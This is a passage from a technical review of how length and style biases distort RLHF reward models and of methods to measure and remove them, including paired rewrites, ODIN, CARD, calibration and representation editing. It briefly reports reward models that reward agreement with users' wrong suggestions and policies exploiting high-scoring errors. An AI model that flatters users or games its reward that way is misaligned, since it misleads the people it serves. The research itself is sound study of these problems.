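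This breaks the invariance because the shift would have to add δ times the length to each version's reward. The two versions share one reward but differ in length, so δ must be zero. Xu and colleagues analyzed their 48 pools both ways, and the table gives the range of log-likelihood in nats.

| Contents in the pool | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for every answer | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
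| One reward for both versions | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

Even a difference of 10.8 nats means that the best value of c made the data about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value tried. The prior can still distort the estimate, but this is now an ordinary error that a developer can control. The estimate was within 0.09 of the best-fitting value with a weak prior on the rewards, and 0.66 away from it with a prior 25 times as strong.

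Both rows of the table use the same choices, so the evidence in the second row comes from the assumption that the two versions are equally good. If the longer version is better by 0.3 because its explanations are easier to follow, the method will return c + 0.3 and count the improvement as bias. The assumption of equal quality is easier to check than a prior, since people can read the two versions and see whether they make the same claims.

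To apply the result to ordinary responses, a developer would probably create two versions of only a sample of them, estimate c from these, and use it for the whole dataset. This works only if c is the same for naturally occurring length as for length the developer added.

### Can a rewrite change only length?

The effect of length depends a good deal on what the extra words are. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers with equal content, it chose the one with authoritative-sounding clauses every time, but Xu and colleagues found that obvious padding counted against a response. These two ways of adding words would give c opposite signs, so a reported length effect is incomplete without a description of how the text became longer.

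Language models also make changes that nobody asked for when they rewrite text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this by changing whether movie reviews start with a vowel, an attribute that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward-model score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points.

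They solve this by rewriting the text a second time, restoring its original attribute, and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos. It scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect was zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites for the same reason.

This cancels the side effects on average, assuming that they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their influence on the score simply adds to the attribute's. A language model corrects typos in both directions, so that side effect fits the first assumption well. Length fits it less well, because a model asked to expand an answer may add facts and one asked to shorten it may drop them. The longer version therefore tends to contain more information whichever rewrite came first, and rewriting twice doesn't remove that difference.

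Using this method, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short responses gave. They suggest much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from poor measurement. They didn't test human annotators, and a reward model that responds little to added length could still have learned from labels people gave for the wrong reasons.

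For some tasks, researchers can hold the important part of quality fixed and check that they have done so. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school math questions because their answers can be made much longer and stay correct. The paper aims to stop longer wording alone from ever making a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, not to make reward models neutral about length in general. Researchers can test for this without settling how long a correct answer should be.

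### Adding filler and cutting content

Another approach is to compare cases where extra length is useful with cases where it isn't. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models as annotators on two sets of answer pairs. In the 50 expansion pairs, a language model had tried to lengthen an answer without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. In the 25 truncation pairs, one answer was complete, at about 485 words, and the other was the same answer cut at the end of a sentence to about 40% of its length.

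An annotator that favors length would choose the longer answer in both sets. One that recognizes completeness but ignores length would rate the expansion pairs as ties and choose the complete answer in the truncation pairs. The expansion score below is the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Annotator | Expansion score | Chose the complete answer |
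|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the complete answers without favoring filler, which is good evidence that they recognized completeness. The results don't establish this for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a simple preference for longer answers would also lead them to choose the complete ones. Soumik nevertheless concludes that all five models can recognize completeness.

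The expansion scores are rough. With only 50 pairs, chance could easily account for Claude's −0.12. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, and Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the filler and was also one of the annotators. The scores also changed with the instructions. When Soumik asked the models to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06, so a value of c measured with one set of instructions may be wrong for another.

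The closest human result comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, where the majority choices would give an expansion score of about −0.33, ignoring ties. The scores aren't directly comparable because the pairs were different. The study also had no truncation pairs, so it's unclear whether the same people would have preferred longer responses when the extra length added something.

### Trusted anchors

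If researchers can't create new versions of responses, they can collect a few labels from a better source, such as experts. Suppose trusted annotators who are unaffected by length choose response A over B 65% of the time, so B's log-odds are −0.6. The ordinary annotators choose B 55% of the time, so their log-odds for B are +0.2. B is longer by one unit, so the difference of 0.8 is c. This calculation requires repeated labels on the same pair, or many similar pairs, and assumes that both groups respond equally strongly to quality.

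Xu and colleagues propose a simpler test that uses trusted anchors only to decide whether to apply a correction. A developer fits a model to the ordinary annotators' comparisons twice, without and with a length term, and checks how many anchors each version predicts correctly. The developer applies the correction only if the corrected version does at least as well.

They tried this on 60 pools in which length was a real sign of quality, so correcting for it would be a mistake. For each pool they drew 100 different sets of anchors, giving 6,000 decisions. With five anchors per set, the test wrongly applied the correction twice. With ten or more, it never did. But repeated draws from one pool are not independent, so the result for ten or more anchors is better counted as zero failures in 60 pools, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% per pool.

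Two versions of a model should often tie on five anchors, and the published rule applies the correction even on a tie, so it would be surprising to see only two mistakes in 6,000 decisions. The test actually used probably required the corrected version to do clearly better.

The test is also very cautious. In pools where the correction would have helped, the test applied it only 22% of the time with five anchors and 59% with 40. With 40 anchors, the method found 76% of the top answers, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. Those 40 labels cost about 14 cents from a stronger language model, ten times as much as all the cheap model's comparisons, although a developer could reuse the decision for similar tasks. Human labels would cost more. Using a language model as the trusted source brings back the problem with Nectar, because labels from a model that favors long answers will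 support leaving the bias in place.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

The difficulty with length is a special case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as having a reward function, which represents what they want, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behavior and contains all their biases. In preference labeling, the planner is the choice model, with its logistic curve, κ and c. An observer sees only the behavior, which is compatible with any reward function because one possible planner produces that behavior whatever the person wants.

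Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation selects the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A very short program can describe a person as perfectly rational and wanting exactly what they do, or as wanting nothing and just behaving that way. A realistic account of someone's biases takes a much longer program.

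If we choose the simplest account of length, we get the row of the table with c = 0, which needs no bias term. It treats every preference for longer responses as a sign of quality, as an ordinary reward model does.

We also can't use simplicity to tell a reasonable explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and assume that annotators tend to choose the worse response, the predicted choices are the same and the description is hardly any longer. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out by assuming that annotators tend to choose the better response. Few people would object to that assumption, but we can't infer it from the choices alone.

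Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", meaning that they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake and that no amount of observed behavior can supply them. They compare the problem to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People regularly agree about when someone else is being irrational, but Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to the many normative assumptions people already share.

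Their result is much more pessimistic than the one about c because it allows any planner. Once a developer accepts the formula for the log-odds, the only remaining unknown about length is a single number, which a good set of paired renderings can estimate. The general argument still applies to the formula and to the judgment that two versions of a response are equally good.

Information other than choices may help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. Her action doesn't show which, but someone who could see her reasoning, and knew what each step represented, could tell. Researchers can examine the internal computations of a language-model annotator,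 and they can ask people for their reasons or record how long they spent reading. But they would need further assumptions to get a value for c from any of this.

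## Training or adjusting a reward model to remove a bias

A developer who has measured a length coefficient, perhaps with paired renderings, still has to use it to correct the reward model. They can change the training data or the loss, or adjust the finished model. Most published methods skip the measurement and rely on an assumption about how much of the length effect to remove.

### Changing the training data

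The simplest change is to sample the preference records so that longer responses win less often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), where they trained small reward models to decide which records to keep for training a language model. They used UltraFeedback, where a language model supplied the labels, and HelpSteer, where people did. If the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one in a share f of the records, they draw a share

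f′ = σ((2f − 1)/τ)

of the new training set from those records. The setting τ controls the balance. If f is 60%, a τ of 1 gives 55% and a τ of 5 gives 51%. A τ below about 0.5 makes the imbalance worse, and at 0.1 the share rises to 88%.

To balance a dataset by lowering the longer response's win rate from 60% to 50%, a developer keeps the records in which the longer response won at two thirds the rate of the others. This multiplies the longer response's odds of winning by two thirds in every pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning equal the difference in reward, so the longer response's reward falls by 0.41 relative to the shorter one's. The reduction is the same whether the response is ten words longer or a thousand, and whether or not the extra words are useful. Full balancing is therefore right only if annotators who ignored length would choose the longer response half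 the time.

Another option is to add new pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents Crome, a method that starts from a list of the attributes that should determine quality for a task. A language model then rewrites responses to make two kinds of pair. In a causal pair, one version is better on a single listed attribute and is labeled as the preferred one. In a neutral pair, the responses differ in other ways, while the listed attributes stay the same or don't matter. For example, two responses to one question can become a neutral pair when they are attached to an unrelated question that neither answers.

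Neutral pairs address a problem with the retraining in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where the unwanted attribute appeared only in losing responses and the reward models learned to penalize it. A developer can treat a neutral pair as a tie, which counts as half a win for each response. With a score difference of d, the loss is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

This is lowest when d is zero, so training pulls the two versions toward the same score.

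Crome's training therefore relies on the same equal-quality assumption as paired rendering. If the list leaves out something useful, such as a clear layout, the neutral pairs can teach the reward model to ignore it. Pairs attached to an unrelated question teach the model not to reward length when both responses are useless, but this may not carry over to responses that answer the question.

### Adding a bias term to the loss

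If the developer already has a value for c, the loss for each record can include it:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + c·(z(chosen) − z(rejected))).

Because the added term accounts for the length bias, the network can fit the labels by learning apparent quality minus c·z. After training, the developer uses r without the added term. Suppose c is 0.4 per hundred words and one response is 150 words longer than the other. If the network scores the two equally, the model gives the longer one a 65% chance of winning. The gradient is then 0.35 if the label favors the longer response and 0.65 if it favors the shorter one, so wins by shorter responses have more influence on the reward.

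This works only if c comes from somewhere else, since the preference labels can't determine it.

The sign of the term also matters. Zhang and colleagues subtract a positive multiple of the length difference from the log-odds during training, so the network has to reward length more strongly to fit the same labels. They subtract the same multiple of the length difference when scoring new pairs, which cancels the extra reward. With a network flexible enough to fit the labels, the final scores would therefore be the ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report worse results when they set the multiple to zero, perhaps because training starts with a penalty on length and stops before the network has fully undone it. The size of the correction would then depend on how long training lasts.

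Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four features to text-based reward models: length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. They tested the models on human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, measuring how well scores separated chosen from rejected responses (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Without the features, all ten language models they tested scored below 0.74, and with them the best reached 0.84. The features helped predict people's choices, but any length bias in those choices remains in the reward. A reward model without the bias might predict the same labels less well, so accuracy on ordinary labels is a poor test of whether a correction worked.

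### Early methods with a separate length model

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried replacing the single number c with a learned component that they could discard after training. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) uses a product of experts, with one model for quality and another for length bias. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the models give the first response log-odds of a and b, its combined probability is

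σ(a)σ(b) / (σ(a)σ(b) + σ(−a)σ(−b)) = σ(a + b).

The log-odds add, as in the distorted-choice model, with b as the bias term. After training, the developer keeps only the quality model.

The method requires the bias model to learn the whole bias and nothing else. A bias model given only response length can still learn the entire tendency for longer responses to win, including the part that comes from better content. One given the text can learn even more about quality, and the developer loses that information when discarding the bias model. If the bias model learns too little of the length bias, the quality model keeps some of it.

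*ODIN* (2024) puts both components in one network. A reward model normally turns its internal representation of a response into a score with a single final layer, called a head. ODIN trains two heads, one to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, this method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the language models trained with the reward improved significantly.

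But a reward model's scores should be uncorrelated with length only if latent reward is also uncorrelated with length. *One Bias After Another* reports that Bu and colleagues observed in 2025 that existing methods for separating out length often overcorrect.

### A method with recovery guarantees

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that information related to a bias can be separated from the rest under certain conditions. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt-response pair. A measured attribute S, such as length, represents the bias. They call the hidden variables that are statistically dependent on S "spurious" and the rest "bias-free".

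Their first theorem says that a model can recover all the information in the bias-free variables, and nothing from the spurious ones, if

- the function from hidden variables to text is invertible, so the text determines every hidden variable,
- the learned model has the assumed structure and matches the joint distribution of texts and S, and
- any event that depends on the spurious variables has different probabilities for at least two values of S.

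The practical version, called CARD, has two stages. The first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a small set of variables and reconstructs the text from them. Its loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, a term that fits the variables to a distribution that depends on S, and a penalty for dependence between S and the variables meant to be free of bias. The second stage trains a small reward model on those bias-free variables alone, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

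The guarantee concerns statistical independence, not relevance to quality. If careful answers tend to be longer, carefulness is statistically dependent on length and therefore counts as spurious. The method can then satisfy the theorem and still discard something people value. It makes a stronger assumption than ODIN, because two variables can be uncorrelated and still dependent.

A second theorem requires several annotators instead of a measured attribute. Each annotator's reward must be a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. Both the variables and the annotators' weights must vary enough to cover every direction. Every annotator must care about all the bias-free variables, and no spurious variable may affect every annotator. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a bias all annotators share from a legitimate preference. If every annotator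 favors longer answers to some degree, the method will keep that preference.

Their experiments cover only the version with a measured attribute. On artificial data, the recovered variables matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. They then tested CARD on text with biases they had added. In one dataset, they inserted "Yes, you are right." mostly into correct answers during training and varied this pattern in the tests. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives accuracy in the worst test condition.

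| Reward model | Added agreement | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the recovered variables already reached 55%, so most of the improvement did not come from discarding the spurious ones. Discarding them did reduce a measure of reliance on color and size from 0.42 to 0.15. The experiments didn't test length bias, and because the preferred response was always the correct answer, they don't show how well the method works on annotators' preferences.

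### Length penalties and residualization

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its scores. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length. Residualization fits a line that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction.

The table applies both to four responses to the same prompt. Lengths are in hundreds of words. The true length bias is 0.3 per hundred words, and the penalty is 0.6.

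| Response | Length | Latent reward | Apparent quality | After penalty | After residualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | 4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Response D is the best, but both corrections rank B first. The fitted line has a slope of 0.7 per hundred words, which is the sum of the 0.3 bias and a real increase in quality of 0.4. The line predicts a score of 2.6 for D, which is the score it received, so its residual is zero. Residualization also gives A and C equal scores, although C is better by 0.8. The uncorrected scores correctly rank D first, and their only ranking error is placing C above B.

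A penalty of 0.3 would recover the latent rewards exactly, but the developer can't get that number from the scores. If the latent rewards of A, B, C and D were instead 1.0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, they would have no linear trend with length, so the slope would be 0.3 and residualization would recover every difference in latent reward. The penalty of 0.6 would still remove too much.

Reward models also use different scales, so the same penalty can affect one much more than another. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, the average difference in reward between chosen and rejected responses was 10.7 for one model in *One Bias After Another* and 2.8 for a second.

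### Calibration with a curve

The method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) is a form of residualization that uses a curve instead of a single straight line, so the estimated bias can level off or change direction as responses get longer. To estimate the bias at a given length, it fits a line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones. It then subtracts the fitted value at that length. The method needs only responses and their scores. It assumes that the bias depends only on length and changes slowly with it, and, like ordinary residualization, it treats the whole trend as bias.

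Calibration can go wrong when it pools responses to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has responses of 500 and 600 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four scores has a slope of 0.47 per hundred words. Subtracting this trend would make the longer response to each prompt score 0.47 lower than the shorter one, though they are equally good. The difference between the two prompts' scores may also be meaningless, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores.

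*One Bias After Another* found this problem when it tested calibration on five reward models. A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval. Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but increased it from 0.10 to 0.12 within prompts. In three of the models, a small positive correlation became negative, in one case from 0.09 to −0.23. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each math question, calibration lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%.

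A developer with several responses per prompt could avoid this problem by subtracting each prompt's average score and length before fitting the curve. But the calibration would still remove any part of the score that longer responses earn by actually being better.

Another test shows how far calibration can overshoot. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones. The table shows the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX.

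| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Calibration left FsfairX's overall accuracy unchanged but replaced its bias toward elaborate responses with one toward plain responses, so it did much better when the correct response was plain. The length penalty, set at 0.001 per character (roughly 0.6 per hundred words) as in the example with four responses, reduced the original bias without reversing it.

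Shinoda and colleagues then used FsfairX and a smaller reward model, GRM, to label responses, and trained two language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on the labels. In all four combinations, the length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and lowered the ordinary win rate. For Llama 3 trained on GRM's labels, the length-controlled rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5% while the ordinary rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%.

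GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. These results don't show whether the penalty helped. If the extra text was padding, the length-controlled rate is the better measure, but if it was useful, the ordinary rate may be better. The penalty on GRM also raised Gemma 2's average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. This may be an example of the problem *Reward Bias Substitution* describes, where correcting one bias strengthens another.

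### Removing a direction from the internal representation

*One Bias After Another* also presents a method that changes how a reward model represents a response just before scoring it. This representation is a list of numbers, h, which the final layer converts to a score. The researchers collected concise and verbose correct answers to grade-school math questions. They subtracted the average h of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. For each new response, they replace h with

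h − α(p·h)p,

where α controls how much of the direction to remove. With α = 1, the new h has no component along p. The final layer then computes the score as usual, so the reward model doesn't need retraining.

The method assumes that the concise and verbose answers are equally good, and that p contains no other information about quality. In some of the models, one direction contained almost all the linear information about verbosity. In one, a simple classifier could tell verbose from concise answers almost perfectly before that direction was removed, and performed at chance afterwards. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the classifier still did much better than chance after the removal.

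To test for length bias, the researchers measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171, and the verbose correct answers 477.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
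| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of these reward models, performed at chance on concise answers, so its high accuracy on verbose ones came from favoring length. Removing the direction left its accuracy slightly below chance for both kinds of answer.

The four newer models had the opposite bias, with lower accuracy when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to eliminate a preference for longer responses, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can make a reward model penalize verbosity. Some of the penalty may be justified if the 8-billion-parameter language model that wrote the verbose answers introduced mistakes. Even so, a developer who assumes every reward model favors length and adds a length penalty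 could make this bias worse.

The usual diagnostic would not reveal this. On RewardBench2, the newer models' scores still correlated positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47, probably because the longer responses were often better. Residualization would treat this correlation as a bias toward length and lower the scores of long responses even further. Removing the direction, by contrast, increased AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

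Removing the verbosity direction caused little general damage. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each math question, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The AlpacaEval test used a new direction, built from the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt. These responses also differ in content, so this direction may include some real quality.

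The researchers applied the same approach to hedging, using pairs that differed only in whether the answer began with an expression of uncertainty. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a 3.6-point gain to a 1.8-point loss, depending on the reward model.

They had more mixed results when they attached a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence rating to each answer. A good reward model should favor high confidence when it can identify the correct answer and low confidence when it can't. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when α was 0.5 but fell to 0.10 when α was 1, because removing the directions completely also removed useful information. Researchers need to know the correct answers to find the best α.

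The method failed for reward models that favor agreement with the user. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, removing the agreement direction reduced the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B followed users' wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But when the model was originally wrong and the user suggested the correct answer, it followed the suggestion only 37.2% of the time, down from 82.6%. Agreement sometimes indicates a good answer, so removing the agreement direction also removes some of the signal for quality.

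### Holding neurons at typical values

Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the computation, on individual neurons. They measured five attributes of the responses in 500 benchmark examples: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each attribute, they selected the neurons whose activations had the strongest positive and negative correlations with it. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples.

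If m* stands for these median values, the corrected difference between two responses is

r(y₁, m*) − r(y₂, m*).

This estimates how the scores would differ if the selected neurons had the same activation for each response. It removes nothing but bias if these neurons carry no information about quality, which correlation can't establish. For example, a neuron that responds to the number of separate points in an answer would also correlate with length.

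The number of neurons was chosen to maximize accuracy on the 500 labeled examples, so those labels helped set the strength of the correction. The method uses them somewhat like a trusted reference, and the correction depends on how well they distinguish quality from style.

The paper reports that its method avoids the trade-offs of length penalties and calibration. This holds for FsfairX on RM-Bench, where accuracy changed by less than 1 point at every difficulty level. But the correction altered only 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons and hardly reduced its length bias. When FsfairX labeled responses for training, it preferred the longer one in 63.2% of pairs before the correction and 63.4% after.

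For GRM, the correction altered 1.7% of neurons and lowered this share from 54.9% to 51.7%. Llama 3 trained on the corrected labels had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, both with and without length control. Gemma 2's length-controlled win rate rose by 0.4 points, but its ordinary win rate fell by 0.6. These are small changes judged by a language model, so they are only weak evidence that the method removes bias without reducing quality.

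### What each method assumes

| Method | Assumption that separates reward from bias | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Longer responses would win half the time without length bias | Preference labels and lengths |
| Crome | The listed attributes cover everything of value, and neutral rewrites preserve them | Preference labels, a list of attributes and rewritten responses |
| Length term in the loss | The supplied c is correct | Preference labels, lengths and an outside estimate of c |
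| Product of experts | The bias model learns all of the bias and none of the quality | Preference labels |
| ODIN | Quality is uncorrelated with length | Preference labels and lengths |
| CARD, measured attribute | Everything of value is independent of the attribute | Preference labels, texts and attribute values |
| CARD theory, no measured attribute | Every annotator cares about everything of value, and no bias affects them all | Texts and separate rewards from several annotators |
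| Length penalty | The chosen penalty equals the bias | Scores and lengths |
| Residualization or calibration | The whole trend of reward with length is bias | Scores and lengths for many responses |
| Removing a direction | The paired responses are equally good, and the direction contains no other information about quality | Paired responses and access to the final representation |
| Fixing neurons | The selected neurons carry only bias | Labeled examples, attribute values and access to neurons |

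## What happens when the assumed bias model is wrong

Suppose response B is better than response A by 0.3 in log-odds, and B's extra length adds another 0.3. The total gap is then 0.6, so annotators choose B about 65% of the time. A developer who believes that the length bonus is 0.8 subtracts it from 0.6 and gets −0.2, so the corrected reward ranks B below A. The uncorrected reward overstates B's lead but ranks the two responses correctly.

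### Ways to be wrong

If a developer uses a length coefficient of 0.8 per hundred words when the true value is 0.3, the corrected reward favors shorter responses by 0.5 per hundred words. For two responses 100 words apart, it gets the ranking wrong whenever the longer one is better by less than 0.5. The uncorrected reward gets the ranking wrong when the shorter one is better by less than 0.3. Which mistake is more common depends on how often longer responses are better.

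The assumed shape of the bias can also be wrong. Suppose an extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the log-odds, but an extra 400 adds only 0.4. A linear correction fitted to pairs that differ by 100 words subtracts 1.2 when the difference is 400 words, which is 0.8 too much. Making no correction would leave an error of only 0.4. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticizes earlier length corrections for assuming a straight line or not describing the shape at all. It fits a curve instead and reports better benchmark results.

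A model with one length coefficient c assumes that all annotators have the same length bias. Suppose half of them ignore length and half give the longer response a bonus of 2. When the two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 69% of the combined votes, as if the bonus were 0.8. The apparent bonus is 1.2 when the longer response is worse by 2 and 0.6 when it is better by 2, so no single c fits all three cases.

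Human annotators differ systematically. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with the same rubric. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and in interviews, consistent differences were traced to incompatible clinical frameworks. Datasets also differ. In another study the paper cites, a rule that prefers neutral answers to informative ones matched 58% of the relevant human labels in the PRISM dataset but only 41% in Chatbot Arena data.

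Accurately correcting one bias can do harm if the developer overlooks a second bias that was offsetting it. Suppose a caveat about what is uncertain would make an answer better by 0.2. The caveat also adds 0.6 to the answer's score by making it longer and subtracts 0.5 by making it sound less confident, so the answer scores 0.3 higher with the caveat. If the developer removes only the 0.6 length effect, the answer scores 0.3 lower with the caveat, and the reward favors the worse answer.

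Finally, the developer may treat a legitimate preference as bias. If B's extra length in the opening example consists of useful information, B's true lead over A is 0.6 and the developer should subtract nothing.

Labels can reveal some of these mistakes. For example, estimating the length effect separately for different annotators or length ranges can show that a single coefficient is too simple. But comparisons alone don't determine c, so they can't show that it is too large or that annotators had good reason to prefer longer answers.

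### How much damage a small error can do

No choice model is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for rewards inferred from demonstrations. An observer watches someone act, assumes a model of how people act, and picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable.

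They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behavior. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of the real to the assumed probabilities of the person's actions, and it is zero when the two match. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

They first show that, for any observed set of actions and any assumed model, they can construct a person whose behavior is as close to the model as anyone likes but whose reward the observer gets wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. Every observed action is the one this person was most likely to take, so unlucky data can't explain the error.

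The construction needs continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. The person behaves as the model assumes, except that under one particular reward they are far more likely (a billion times, in the published example) to act within a tiny interval around each observed action. The intervals are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence, but all the observed actions fall inside them, so the data are overwhelming evidence for that reward. An observer using the assumed model misses this evidence completely. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

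They then prove a bound for better-behaved people. As the reward parameters vary, the log-probability of each action must curve downward everywhere by at least some amount k. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises can't become more likely again as it rises further. The bound is then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average KL divergence,

so improving the model lowers the limit on the error.

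Hong and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong bias model with simulated biases and with ten people who played a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the reward using assumed models that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model got closer to how the players behaved, and no small mismatch caused a large error. However, the only unknown in the reward was one number, the location of the landing pad, so the test couldn't show what happens when two factors could explain the same preference, as quality and length can.

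### From demonstrations to pairwise labels

A preference label has only two possible values, so a distortion can't go unnoticed by affecting only a narrow range of actions. The Bradley–Terry model also has a suitable shape, because the log-probability of a choice is concave in the log-odds Δ. Its downward curvature is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which equals 0.25 when the odds are even.

In the opening example, suppose the developer ignores the length bonus of 0.3 and estimates B's lead from many labels. The assumed model predicts that annotators will choose B 57% of the time, but they choose it 65% of the time, a divergence of 0.0106. If true leads are never larger than 1, the curvature is at least 0.168, and the bound on the error in the lead is 0.35. The actual error is 0.3. If leads can be as large as 4, the curvature can fall to 0.013 and the bound rises to 1.27, because a lopsided comparison gives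 little information about the exact size of the lead.

The bound is useless for the ambiguity between quality and length. Shifting value from one to the other doesn't change any choice, so the curvature in that direction is zero and 2/k is infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the data identify the reward. Their condition must also hold for every single choice, but one comparison provides no information about responses outside it. Nothing guarantees the required curvature in the parameters of a neural network.

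*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low average error in a reward model does not generally guarantee good performance from the system trained on it. Training favors responses with unusually high scores, and these may be the ones the reward model gets wrong.

### The default model and an approximate one

A developer who leaves out the bias is still using a model of the annotator, and it may be a bad one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In one set of small artificial problems, an observer watched a simulated person act and updated its beliefs about which of 64 possible combinations of rewards was the true one. The observer used either the correct model of the bias or a default model in which people usually choose the better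 action but make random mistakes. The default corresponds to the Bradley–Terry model without bias terms.

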